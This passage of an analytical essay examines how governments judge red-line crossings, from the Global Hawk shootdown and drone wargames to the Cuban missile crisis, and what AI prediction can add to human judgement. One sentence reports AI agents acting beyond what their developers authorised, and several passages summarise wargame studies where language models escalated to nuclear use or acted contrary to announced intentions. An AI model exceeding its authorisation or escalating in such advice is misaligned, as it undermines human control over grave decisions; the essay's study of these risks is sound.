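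Six months later, on 23 November, North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. It was obvious who was firing, and South Korean guns on the island replied within about a quarter of an hour. Judging that a red line has been crossed does not always take weeks. It did in the spring because the weapon was hidden and the witnesses had seen only a flash.

### The Global Hawk, 2019

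Iran and the United States agree on when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf region, but not on where. Iran's *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2019) places the event at 04:05 local time on 20 June 2019, inside Iranian airspace and after repeated radio warnings. U.S. Central Command (2019) gave the time as 11:35 p.m. GMT on 19 June, which is the same moment, but placed the drone, an RQ-4 Global Hawk, in international airspace over the Strait of Hormuz. In another Central Command statement, an American general said it was about 34 kilometres from the nearest point on the Iranian coast. A state's airspace extends about 22 kilometres out to sea, so if the American figure was right, the drone was at least 12 kilometres outside Iranian airspace, a distance a Global Hawk covers in little more than a minute.

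Iran openly said that it had fired the missile, but American accounts of its intent differed. The American air commander in the region described the shootdown as an attempt to disrupt surveillance after recent threats to shipping, according to the statement from U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019). PBS (2019) carried a report that, a few minutes after a senior officer gave this explanation, President Trump said he could not imagine the attack was intentional and suspected that "a general or somebody" had ordered it by mistake. Axios (2019) quoted Trump as suggesting that it might have been someone "loose and stupid". He may have believed this, or he may have been offering Iran a way out, since leaders can use public statements about intent to bargain.

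By the next day Trump had changed his answer, saying in the American Presidency Project's *Interview with Chuck Todd of NBC News* (2019) that he thought Iran had done it "on purpose". On 22 June he said that it was "probably intentional", but that regardless, the Iranians had targeted something without a person in it, as recorded in Iran Watch's *Remarks by President Trump Before Marine One Departure (Excerpts)* (2019). His view of their intent cannot explain why he held back, because he had moved towards blaming Iran's leaders while becoming less willing to kill Iranians.

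Both governments seem to have distinguished between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. According to The Iran Primer, Iran claimed that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard had also entered its airspace and that it had chosen not to shoot. The figure of 35 is doubtful, since MPR News' *Trump says he called off strike on Iran* (2019) gives the normal crew as nine. But Trump described Iran's reasoning similarly, saying that the Iranians knew they would be hit very hard if they attacked a plane with a person in it. Both sides made these statements afterwards and had reasons to make them, so the statements are weak evidence of what either side believed when Iran fired the missile.

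Iran invoked Article 51 without calling the drone flight an armed attack, although it had argued in its earlier case before the International Court that an armed attack was narrower than an unlawful use of force. Ingber and Haque observe that Iran's letter brought it closer to the American view, which would make it easier for all sides to justify armed responses to minor incursions. They think Iran had a safer argument, that a state may shoot down an intruding drone over its own territory without claiming self-defence. That argument would have failed if the drone was where the Americans said it was. The United States would then have had a grievance, but whether the loss of an unarmed drone justified air strikes would still have depended on which reading of Article 51 one accepted.

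Trump based his decision on the expected number of deaths, not on any of this. He told NBC that a plan was ready, subject to his approval, when he asked how many Iranians would die, and that his generals answered about 150. As Euronews (2019) reported, he decided that this was not proportionate to the loss of a drone. Accounts differ on how close he came to striking. According to The Forge, Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, whereas he maintained that he was still deciding. On either account, he considered the expected deaths very late. The United States instead carried out a cyberattack on Iranian radars and missile batteries. That restraint did not end the quarrel, and the two countries have fought since.

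### When nobody was aboard

Trump's reaction to an empty aircraft might have been peculiar to him, but Russia may also have treated crewed and uncrewed aircraft differently in 2015. It did not visibly respond when Turkey shot down a Russian drone, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later. The two incidents differed in other ways, however. To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran the same crisis several times and changed only the aircraft.

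He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, which played planners at an American air operations centre. The fictional state of Katunia had used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had thirty minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander and could propose any response.

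All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike. None of the four drone teams did, proposing diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and displays of force instead. "We are not going to war over a Predator," an army officer said, and several players joked about the loss. The teams that had lost a crew spoke more emotionally but also tried to limit the damage. One team argued over whether to destroy an entire company of missile launchers and settled on a single site.

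Seven teams is a small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof. But if exactly three of the seven would have struck whatever they had been told, the chance that random assignment would have given the crewed aircraft to those three is 1 in 35. He also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they too favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The difference remained even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued, so anger over deaths does not fully explain it.

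The players were American military personnel rather than elected leaders, faced no real consequences, and responded to a single incident. Lin-Greenberg expects patience to run out if an opponent keeps shooting down drones. A crew's deaths also don't make a strike inevitable. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States assembled a large force but never attacked. South Korea lost 46 sailors on the Cheonan and did not attack either. The games show that a crew's deaths make planners more inclined to recommend force, but not whether a president will follow the recommendation.

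Restraint may also encourage further attacks, since a state that expects no punishment for destroying drones has less reason to leave them alone. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The Forge is more pessimistic. It cites an incident in February 2018, when Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone from Syria and then bombed its launch base. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel responded with further strikes near Damascus. The case shows how quickly an incident that begins with an uncrewed aircraft can put people in danger. It does not contradict the wargames, because Israel was not deciding how to respond to the loss of its own drone.

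In the games, the teams disagreed about what response the violation deserved, even though the opponent, the weapon, the place and the legal violation were all the same. This is awkward for a government with a red line around "our aircraft", because it may not discover that it considers drones a lesser loss until it has lost one.

### How sure is sure enough

The teams knew who had fired, but real governments are often less certain and have to decide how much doubt they can tolerate. The numbers in the following example are invented.

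Suppose a patrol boat fires on another state's vessel, and past incidents suggest a probability of 0.2 that the boat's government ordered it. An intercepted message then arrives that would appear with probability 0.9 if the government had given the order and 0.3 if it had not. Out of 100 such incidents, the government would have ordered 20, and 18 of those would produce the message. It would not have ordered the other 80, but 24 of those would also produce the message. The probability that the government ordered this attack is therefore 18 out of 42, or about 0.43. That is more than double the initial estimate, but it is still more likely that the government did not order the attack.

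Whether to strike depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose striking a government that gave no order does 10 units of harm, and failing to answer an ordered attack does 4. If p is the probability that the attack was ordered, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − p) from striking and 4 × p from holding back. Striking is better only if p is above 10 ÷ 14, or about 0.71, so at 0.43 the government should wait.

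Now suppose that the harm from an unanswered attack would be 25, perhaps because an ally would conclude that it had no protector and make terms with the opponent. The threshold falls to 10 ÷ 35, or 0.29, and the same message now justifies a strike. The intelligence is no better than before. The threshold fell because leaders rate the harm of an unanswered attack higher, which is a political judgement about allies, voters, reputation and lives.

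A second independent message of the same quality would raise the probability to 0.69, still just below the higher threshold, and a third would raise it to 0.87. But waiting for more messages delays the response, which makes it harder to defend as self-defence. The starting probability of 0.2 is also debatable. An adviser who thinks the opponent orders half of such incidents would reach 0.75 after the first message and recommend a strike at once, even with the harm of an unanswered attack set at only 4. Two advisers can therefore read the same intercept correctly and still disagree because they hold different views of the opponent.

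The example favors force because it counts no harm from a strike on the guilty party. If even a justified strike does a harm of 3 through casualties and the risk of escalation, the original threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.91. The example also allows only one kind of response. A milder measure that would do a harm of 2 if it hit the wrong party, and repair the whole loss of 4 if it hit the right one, is worth taking when the probability of guilt is above 0.33. At 0.43, a government could take that measure and still refuse to bomb. The American choice of a cyberattack in 2019 fits this pattern, although Trump did not give uncertainty about Iran's intent as his reason.

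Leaders could in principle fix all these values before a crisis and have the threshold calculated when the evidence arrives. They would then be deciding how to weigh 150 Iranian lives against a drone before knowing they would face that choice. In 2019 Trump made that comparison only after a strike plan was ready, and then changed his mind.

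## What machines can and cannot contribute to that judgement

President Trump's generals could estimate how many Iranians a strike would kill, but they could not determine whether that was too many to kill over a drone, because the answer depended on what the president cared about. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) base their account of military AI on the difference between these two tasks. Prediction, in their sense, uses data to fill in missing information about the present as well as the future, so identifying a radar contact is a prediction. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much each outcome is worth.

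Goldfarb and Lindsay divide any decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, summarises as data about the situation, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgement about how to act in line with goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so cheaper prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that the human element in war will become more important for armed forces that rely more heavily on AI.

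That conclusion supports the idea that somebody must judge a red line, but it leaves open who and when. If leaders fixed the values in peacetime and left the rest to software, the judgement would still be human, but no human would exercise it during the crisis.

### Applying the distinction to a red line

Each of the six questions that a government faces after a suspected crossing contains some prediction and some judgement.

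| Question | What a machine could estimate | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Whether a sonar trace fits a torpedo or a mine | How long to go on checking |
| Who did it? | The probability for each suspect | What probability is high enough |
| Did leaders order it? | How well intercepts and past conduct fit an order | Whether to hold a state responsible for a rogue officer |
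| Did it fall within the line? | How the opponent probably read the warnings | Whether to insist on the wording |
| Is force lawful? | How courts and governments treated similar cases | Which reading of the law to adopt |
| Which response? | Likely deaths and the likely reply | What the deaths and the stake are worth |

Machines should help most with the first two questions. Armed forces record ships, aircraft and weapons constantly in peacetime, so a model has many examples to learn from, and people can usually check its answers. A classifier trained on enough radar tracks might have recognised the Sokcho's target as birds. But no software could have supplied the evidence from the torpedo parts used in the Cheonan attack while they were still on the seabed.

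Machines have more trouble with the later questions. A model can try to predict how the opponent's leaders understood a warning, but outsiders rarely learn the answer, so it has little to train on. More data would improve that estimate, but it would not settle what a response is worth, because that is a value judgement. For example, it would not settle how to weigh an ally's confidence against the lives of foreign conscripts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to grasp the non-material costs of war, or to slow a problem down until tempers cool. Choosing to slow down requires a judgement about what time is worth, which a faster answer does not provide.

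### Few crises to learn from

Goldfarb and two other economists think AI works best where data are rich and people have confidence in the predictions, according to *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, The Strategy Bridge's review of their book. Dangerous crises between states offer neither. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, calls the evidence behind nuclear theory thin because it consists of theoretical models, limited war games and a small number of historical crises.

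A record of so few crises can establish little about the risk of nuclear use. Suppose ten comparable nuclear crises all ended without nuclear use. If the true chance of nuclear use were one in four each time, ten in a row would still end peacefully about 6 percent of the time. The record therefore makes a risk that high unlikely, but does not exclude it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, raises the possibility of survivorship bias. Every great-power crisis that anyone can study ended without nuclear use, so the restraint may be more fragile than it looks.

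Someone also has to decide which crises are comparable. A blockade of Taiwan would resemble the quarantine of Cuba in some ways, but neither superpower claimed Cuba as its own territory. A model can measure how similar two descriptions are, but historians disagree on questions such as whether the difference over sovereignty outweighs the similarity.

Human leaders have no more precedents to draw on than machines do, and most know fewer of them, so the shortage of cases doesn't show that people judge crises better. It does mean that nobody can establish beforehand how well a machine would judge one, and a leader who delegated the decision would have to take its performance on trust. Voters also take a new president's judgement on trust, but the constitution already gives the president the authority to decide.

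### An opponent who tampers with the evidence

An opponent in a crisis, unlike a storm, might change course because someone has predicted what it will do. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect data and judgement to become attractive targets as armed forces come to depend on them. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), accordingly describes human judgement in its subtitle as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability.

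An opponent could transmit false radio traffic, or repeat a harmless manoeuvre for months until it no longer affected a model's predictions. In the earlier patrol boat example, an intercepted message raised the probability of an ordered attack from 0.2 to 0.43. If a third party could plant that message at will, the message would be equally likely whether or not an attack had been ordered, and the probability would fall back to 0.2.

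People and models can both be deceived, but members of a human staff think in different ways, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. An opponent who obtained a copy could try thousands of tricks on it before the crisis began. But software can compare many more sources than an analyst can, which makes a consistent forgery harder to construct. Whether a model would be easier to deceive than a human staff would depend on the system, and its owners might not find out until a real opponent tried.

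### Aims that change during the crisis

When President Obama prepared to strike Syria in August 2013, hardly anyone was discussing the removal of its chemical weapons. Within two weeks, their removal had become his aim. Software instructed in August to restore the credibility of the US threat would have had no basis for valuing an offer to give up the weapons unless someone had anticipated it.

When their aims change, leaders can give a language model new instructions in seconds, probably faster than a ministry could take them up. But someone still has to notice that the old aim no longer fits and issue the new one. Leaders who keep revising the instructions until the moment of the strike are still making the decision. If they stop a week before, the system acts on what they wanted then, even if their aims have since changed.

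### How far the boundary can move

This argument assumes that judgement will remain a separate task, and recent progress gives some reason to doubt that. Forecasting political events once looked like a human skill because it takes a sense of how governments behave. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, reported in February that people still outperformed AI and projected that AI might overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds, and that other AIs came second and fifth. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had already suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Governments have started to buy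 such forecasts. The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who had said a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, and who has since changed his mind. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter, but his reasoning is worth taking seriously. He still thinks AI generally has worse judgement than people, but he now believes that forecasters often use judgement as a substitute for analysis that would take them too long. A machine that can do a week's research in half an hour has less need of that shortcut. Some of what passes for judgement in a crisis may be the same kind of shortcut. For example, a veteran diplomat's feeling that a rival is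 bluffing could be a compressed memory of past cases, and a machine might be able to examine those cases directly instead.

He also warns that tournament wins are closer to exhibition results than to stringent head-to-head tests. Tournament questions have an agreed wording and are eventually answered, so organisers can score the forecasts and developers can learn from the errors. In a crisis, people may never find out whether a foreign leader ordered an attack.

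Leaders choosing a response also need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will follow if they take a given step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found it significantly worse at them. The experts consulted for the article thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on such questions but expected it to improve gradually.

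Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about causes. Imagine 20 incidents. In ten, the opponent was already determined to go to war, the victim struck back, and eight wars followed. In the other ten, the opponent was backing down, the victim did not strike back, and one war followed. A forecaster relying on this record would put the risk of war at 80 percent after a strike and 10 percent after restraint, although the strikes might not have caused any of the wars.

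A system given a record of everything a president had said and decided might even predict the judgement itself, treating his values as one more unknown to estimate. But presidents make few such choices, and some form their view only when they face one. Trump's record before June 2019 could have supported a forecast of either decision. A correct forecast would still matter mainly when there was no time to ask the president or he could not be reached.

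Better prediction may also help leaders keep control of the decision. Analysis that takes minutes instead of days leaves them more time to argue about what to do. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, political scientists who study trust between adversaries, see a role for AI in nuclear crises as a complement to human decision-making, not a substitute for it. In the workshops behind the European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, AI sometimes exposed hidden assumptions or widened the range of alternatives, and sometimes reinforced overconfidence. Participants tended to trust it when it agreed with them, which limits how well it can correct their thinking.

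Skill at forecasting also does not guarantee obedience. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their most capable agents had acted beyond what their developers had authorised.

### Crises played by language models

Researchers have tested machine judgement more directly by having language models play the leaders of states. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an early experiment that Rivera and colleagues published in January 2024. Five models played out a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 set actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. Every model escalated, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the escalation. The models rarely used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the experiment now matters mainly as the start of a line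 of research.

The best-known recent study is Payne's tournament at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

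News outlets widely reported that the models had gone nuclear in 95 percent of games, a figure that combines two separate counts. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) put the threats in its headline. At least one side made nuclear signals in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 20. At least one side also reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use in 20 games, as Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly reports. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signalling. Even Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), a response to the alarming headlines, gives 95 percent, rather than 100, as the share of games in which at least one side signalled.

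The count of tactical use may be too high. Payne defines it as any action scoring 450 or more, which is where limited nuclear strikes begin. But the higher rungs at 850 and 950 are threats of a strategic attack, in which no weapon goes off, so a side that jumped straight to one of them would seem to count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne's totals also include the results of simulated accidents, which raised some nuclear-level moves by one to three rungs and occurred at least once in 86 percent of games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, for example, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The 95 percent is therefore the share of games in which at least one side's move, chosen or accidental, scored 450 or more.

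The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that acted higher on the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a five-point lead won the game. In one scenario, players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which Payne finds somewhat alarming. But under these rules a concession gave up territory and gained nothing, so a human player who only wanted to win might have avoided concessions too. In this game one side's gain was always the other's loss, whereas Fearon's explanation of bargaining starts from settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

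The scoring does not explain everything, since GPT-5.2 played very differently with and without a deadline under the same scoring. In six games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold once and never won. In eight games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, several of them more threatening, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

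The tournament also tested forecasting against an opponent whose behaviour changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation over 18 turns for threatening more than it carried out. On the last turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then escalated to full strategic war. Its record had been a sound basis for prediction until that turn, which decided the game. Claude's record misled opponents in a different way. Its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but exceeded them in 60 to 70 percent of its moves at higher levels. Opponents could see its recent history and still failed to adjust.

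Keay thinks the King's study offers limited insight into how real escalation works. In his own simulations, he places a model in concrete scenarios, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and repeats them hundreds of times. He gives the model doctrine and historical cases, and requires it to explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear first use tended to occur when a side was about to lose the conventional battle, and it usually stayed limited. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses and further bargaining. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, although his choice of scenarios may have shaped both sets of results. His results differ from Payne's partly because he asked the model to do something different.

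*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that changing the language can change a model's advice on using nuclear weapons. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear power on the last move of a crisis against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent presented the crisis as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, and ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones, although the military situation was identical. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English figure to 93 percent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to the same English prompt produced a figure of 37 percent. Five other models recommended launching in most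 runs whatever the language, so the results don't show that Japanese makes models more peaceful in general.

The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied the framing and the country making the decision. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. They chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

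The gap between under 2 percent and 95 percent comes partly from what each study counts. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games. An average game in the tournament lasted almost 16 turns and so contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the different models, the scoring, and the way each escalation provoked the next.

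The models' inconsistency is more troubling. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed in only 43 percent of cases. For 24 percent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also picked a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues point out that this need not be bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. They also concede that their options left out consulting allies, signalling privately and asking for more information, which governments often do first.

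None of these figures shows how people would have answered, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Payne's summary is that the models were significantly more aggressive than people. The original, which Touchent quotes, says only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario affected them significantly. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) makes this kind of comparison fairly by giving models the same briefings and choices as human participants over several rounds. But even a close match with human players would not show that either had chosen well, because nobody knows the right answer to an imaginary crisis.

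### What the games leave open

These experiments measure how models play, not whether a government would let a model decide. A model that always chose peace would not gain the authority to order a strike by doing so. Leaders would have a reason to refuse that authority to a model that launched in every run, but they might have refused anyway. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues say that they do not support it.

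People who want armed forces to use AI make a similar distinction. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, recommends that the American military use language models to understand how crises escalate, but warns that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that elected leaders are too confident in their own judgement to defer to a machine on a nuclear launch. Experiments on models cannot test that claim because it is about politicians.

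The games are also mostly about nuclear weapons, the extreme case. A government deciding whether software may fire on a patrol boat would learn little from how often a language model threatens a city, and more from the results on consistency. A minister can question an adviser whose advice changes, and can ask a language model the same question five times, but a system with authority to fire would act on its first answer.

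## Why leaders want to keep the power to hold back

Leaders might keep the authority to fire even if a machine gave perfectly consistent answers, for four plausible reasons. A threat works only if the side making it can stop, limited force sends a message only if the opponent thinks someone intended it, leaders take the blame when the use of force goes wrong, and they dislike letting subordinates decide for them. The events of one afternoon in the Cuban missile crisis are relevant to all four.

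### The U-2 over Cuba

On 23 October 1962, the day after he told Americans about the Soviet missiles, President Kennedy approved a plan in case someone attacked a U-2, the high-altitude aircraft photographing the sites. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962), if there was a clear indication of hostile action, Kennedy could expect a recommendation to retaliate at once against the anti-aircraft site most likely to have fired. This came close to a rule, but Kennedy kept the decision for himself. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, could make it only if the president was unavailable and the evidence of "hostile Cuban action" was very clear.

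The word "Cuban" in McNamara's condition would have been a problem for a programmer. According to Zelikow and May, the historians who edited Kennedy's recordings, intelligence briefers had told the same meeting at its start that only Soviet personnel manned the missile sites. If software had been deciding in McNamara's place, a literal reading of his condition would have excluded a Soviet shot, while ignoring the word would have led it to bomb Soviet soldiers.

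On the morning of 27 October 1962, a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson spent more than an hour over Cuba. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructs what happened on the ground from Soviet officers' recollections. General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander, had ordered his troops to fire only if the Americans attacked them directly. But Pliev was ill and had gone to rest after a sleepless night, and his deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, could not reach him. Regimental commanders were demanding permission to shoot, and Grechko feared that Anderson's photographs would be in Washington within hours. He gave the order to fire, telling a fellow general that they would probably both have to answer for it. Two missiles hit the aircraft, and Anderson died.

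Kennedy's advisers knew none of this. At first they knew only that a U-2 was overdue. Another U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace that day through a navigational error, so a missing plane did not prove an attack. When they learned that the plane had been shot down, Kennedy called it an escalation by the Soviets, and McNamara agreed. Neither could reconcile the attack with the letter that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent the night before.

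The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, urging an attack on the site the next day. McNamara thought an invasion had become almost inevitable. Kennedy put off the decision. *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (Bundy, 1962) lists what Kennedy was waiting for: whether the next day's flights met opposition, and replies from Khrushchev and from U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations. Kennedy did give one permission in advance, for American fighters to attack MiG fighters if the MiGs attacked the reconnaissance planes.

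That evening Taylor asked the other chiefs whether to destroy an anti-aircraft site. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said no because it would invite retaliation for little gain, even though he wanted a full air attack by Monday with an invasion to follow. General Earle Wheeler of the Army agreed with him. Taylor objected that they had all recommended retaliation on the 23rd and that it should be "just as wise on the 27th", though the notes add that he had misremembered their position. Wheeler answered that the morning's intelligence had made him fear there were nuclear weapons on the island. Taylor was in effect treating the plan as a rule, and his colleagues would not apply it after circumstances had changed in four days.

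Suppose an automatic rule had required the United States to retaliate when the U-2 was shot down. Confirmation reached the White House late in the afternoon, and McNamara had aircraft on alert to strike known missile sites. A strike that evening would have come in the middle of the night in Moscow, hours before Khrushchev received his defence minister's report on the U-2. He could have learned that the Americans had killed his troops before he learned that his troops had shot down the plane. Pliev had also told Moscow the previous night that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American planes struck Soviet sites, and Khrushchev had approved. The next American aircraft over Cuba would therefore have come under general fire. On 23 October Kennedy's advisers had expected, without definitely deciding, to respond to any further hostile action by disabling the island's anti-aircraft missiles,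 and this fire would have met that condition.

Nobody can say where this would have ended. Khrushchev wanted a way out and might have ignored a single strike. But the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Plan to Destroy Guantanamo* (2008) describes Soviet nuclear weapons stored on the island and preparations to destroy the American naval base there. Khrushchev was alarmed that a subordinate had opened fire, and on 28 October he got his colleagues' approval to dismantle the missiles. The same day, Malinovsky told Pliev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement had been emerging (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962).

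Kennedy had not guessed that Moscow had never authorised the shot. He had misread it, and waiting spared him from acting on the mistake.

### Being able to stop

Schelling held that the threat of pain works only with an assurance, which may be unspoken, that the pain will not come if the victim complies. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes this from ordinary reassurance between states that want to seem harmless. A coercer wants its opponent to be afraid now but to believe that it will be safe if it complies.

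In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book on coercion, the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that whatever a state does to make its threats more credible and severe also undermines its assurance that it won't punish a target that complies. He calls this the assurance dilemma. *The Art of Coercion*, Brown University's short account of the book, reports that strong states get their way only about a third of the time. Pauly argues that this is because targets often expect punishment even if they give in, and so have little reason to comply.

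Lonergan applies this reasoning to autonomous systems. Delegating decisions to AI agents may make a threat more believable if the opponent knows about it. But it may destroy any reassurance if people cannot easily reverse the agents' decisions, or if the opponent merely doubts that they can. Punishment that arrives too fast for anyone to halt does similar harm. Her argument is conceptual, and she offers it for researchers to test.

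A threat can become more credible and less effective at once, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the opponent loses 4 points by complying and 10 if it is punished. It expects punishment with probability 0.6 if it defies the threat and 0.1 if it complies. Its expected loss is 6 from defiance and 5 from compliance, so it complies. Now suppose a machine takes over. The opponent raises its estimate of the probability of punishment for defiance to 0.9, but it also doubts that the machine will recognise compliance, so it raises its estimate for compliance to 0.55. Its expected loss is now 9 from defiance and 9.5 from compliance, so it does better to defy.

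The same arithmetic can favour the machine. If its owner could convince the opponent that the machine would reliably stop, so that the risk after compliance fell to 0.05, the opponent would expect to lose only 4.5 by complying. Human leaders sometimes punish an opponent that has complied, and a leader who has won a concession may be tempted to demand another. Software with no goal beyond the original demand might offer a better guarantee.

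If a state programmed a system to hold back once its opponent complied, the opponent would have to trust code that it could not inspect and that the state could rewrite overnight. Compliance is also often partial. On 27 October 1962, Kennedy asked U Thant whether the Soviet Union would stop work on the bases in Cuba and make the weapons inoperable under UN verification. If the crews had stopped work but left the missiles on their launchers, someone would have had to decide whether that was enough.

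The ability to stop matters most in compellence, where the pain has already begun or a deadline is running. It matters much less when a state is deterring a clear act, such as crossing a border, because there is no attack to call off if the opponent stays put and the sensors work. A person doesn't have to start the attack, either. A system that began the response would meet Schelling's condition if leaders had time to cancel it and the opponent knew that they could.

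### Force that the opponent can read

Slantchev writes that threats in a crisis carry little weight unless a state backs them with military measures. Schelling saw limited war similarly. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, which criticises him, quotes his description of the manoeuvres in limited war as a "bargaining process", which ends when one side makes a final, sufficient concession. In this bargaining, the damage matters less than what the opponent concludes about the government that ordered it.

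An opponent who believes that a machine chose the target and timing of an attack has at least three explanations to consider. The leaders may have ordered the attack and used the machine as a tool. They may have approved a general rule months earlier and not thought about it since. Or the system may have malfunctioned. The opponent can infer much about what the leaders want now only if they gave the order that day.

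Suppose the opponent thinks the government is equally likely to be determined or hesitant. A determined government would order a limited strike with probability 0.8, and a hesitant one with probability 0.2. If the opponent knows that leaders ordered the strike, it will raise its estimate of the probability that the government is determined from 0.5 to 0.8. Now suppose there is also an even chance that a machine would have struck by itself, whichever government was in power. A strike then occurs with probability 0.9 under a determined government and 0.6 under a hesitant one, so seeing a strike raises the opponent's estimate only to 0.6. The strike does the same damage and carries the same risk of retaliation, but the opponent learns much less from it.

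Human officers also confuse the signals between governments. Kennedy and McNamara took Grechko's shot for a signal from Moscow, which it was not. Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson was the one at the meeting who said that nobody could conclude anything from the firing on a reconnaissance plane.

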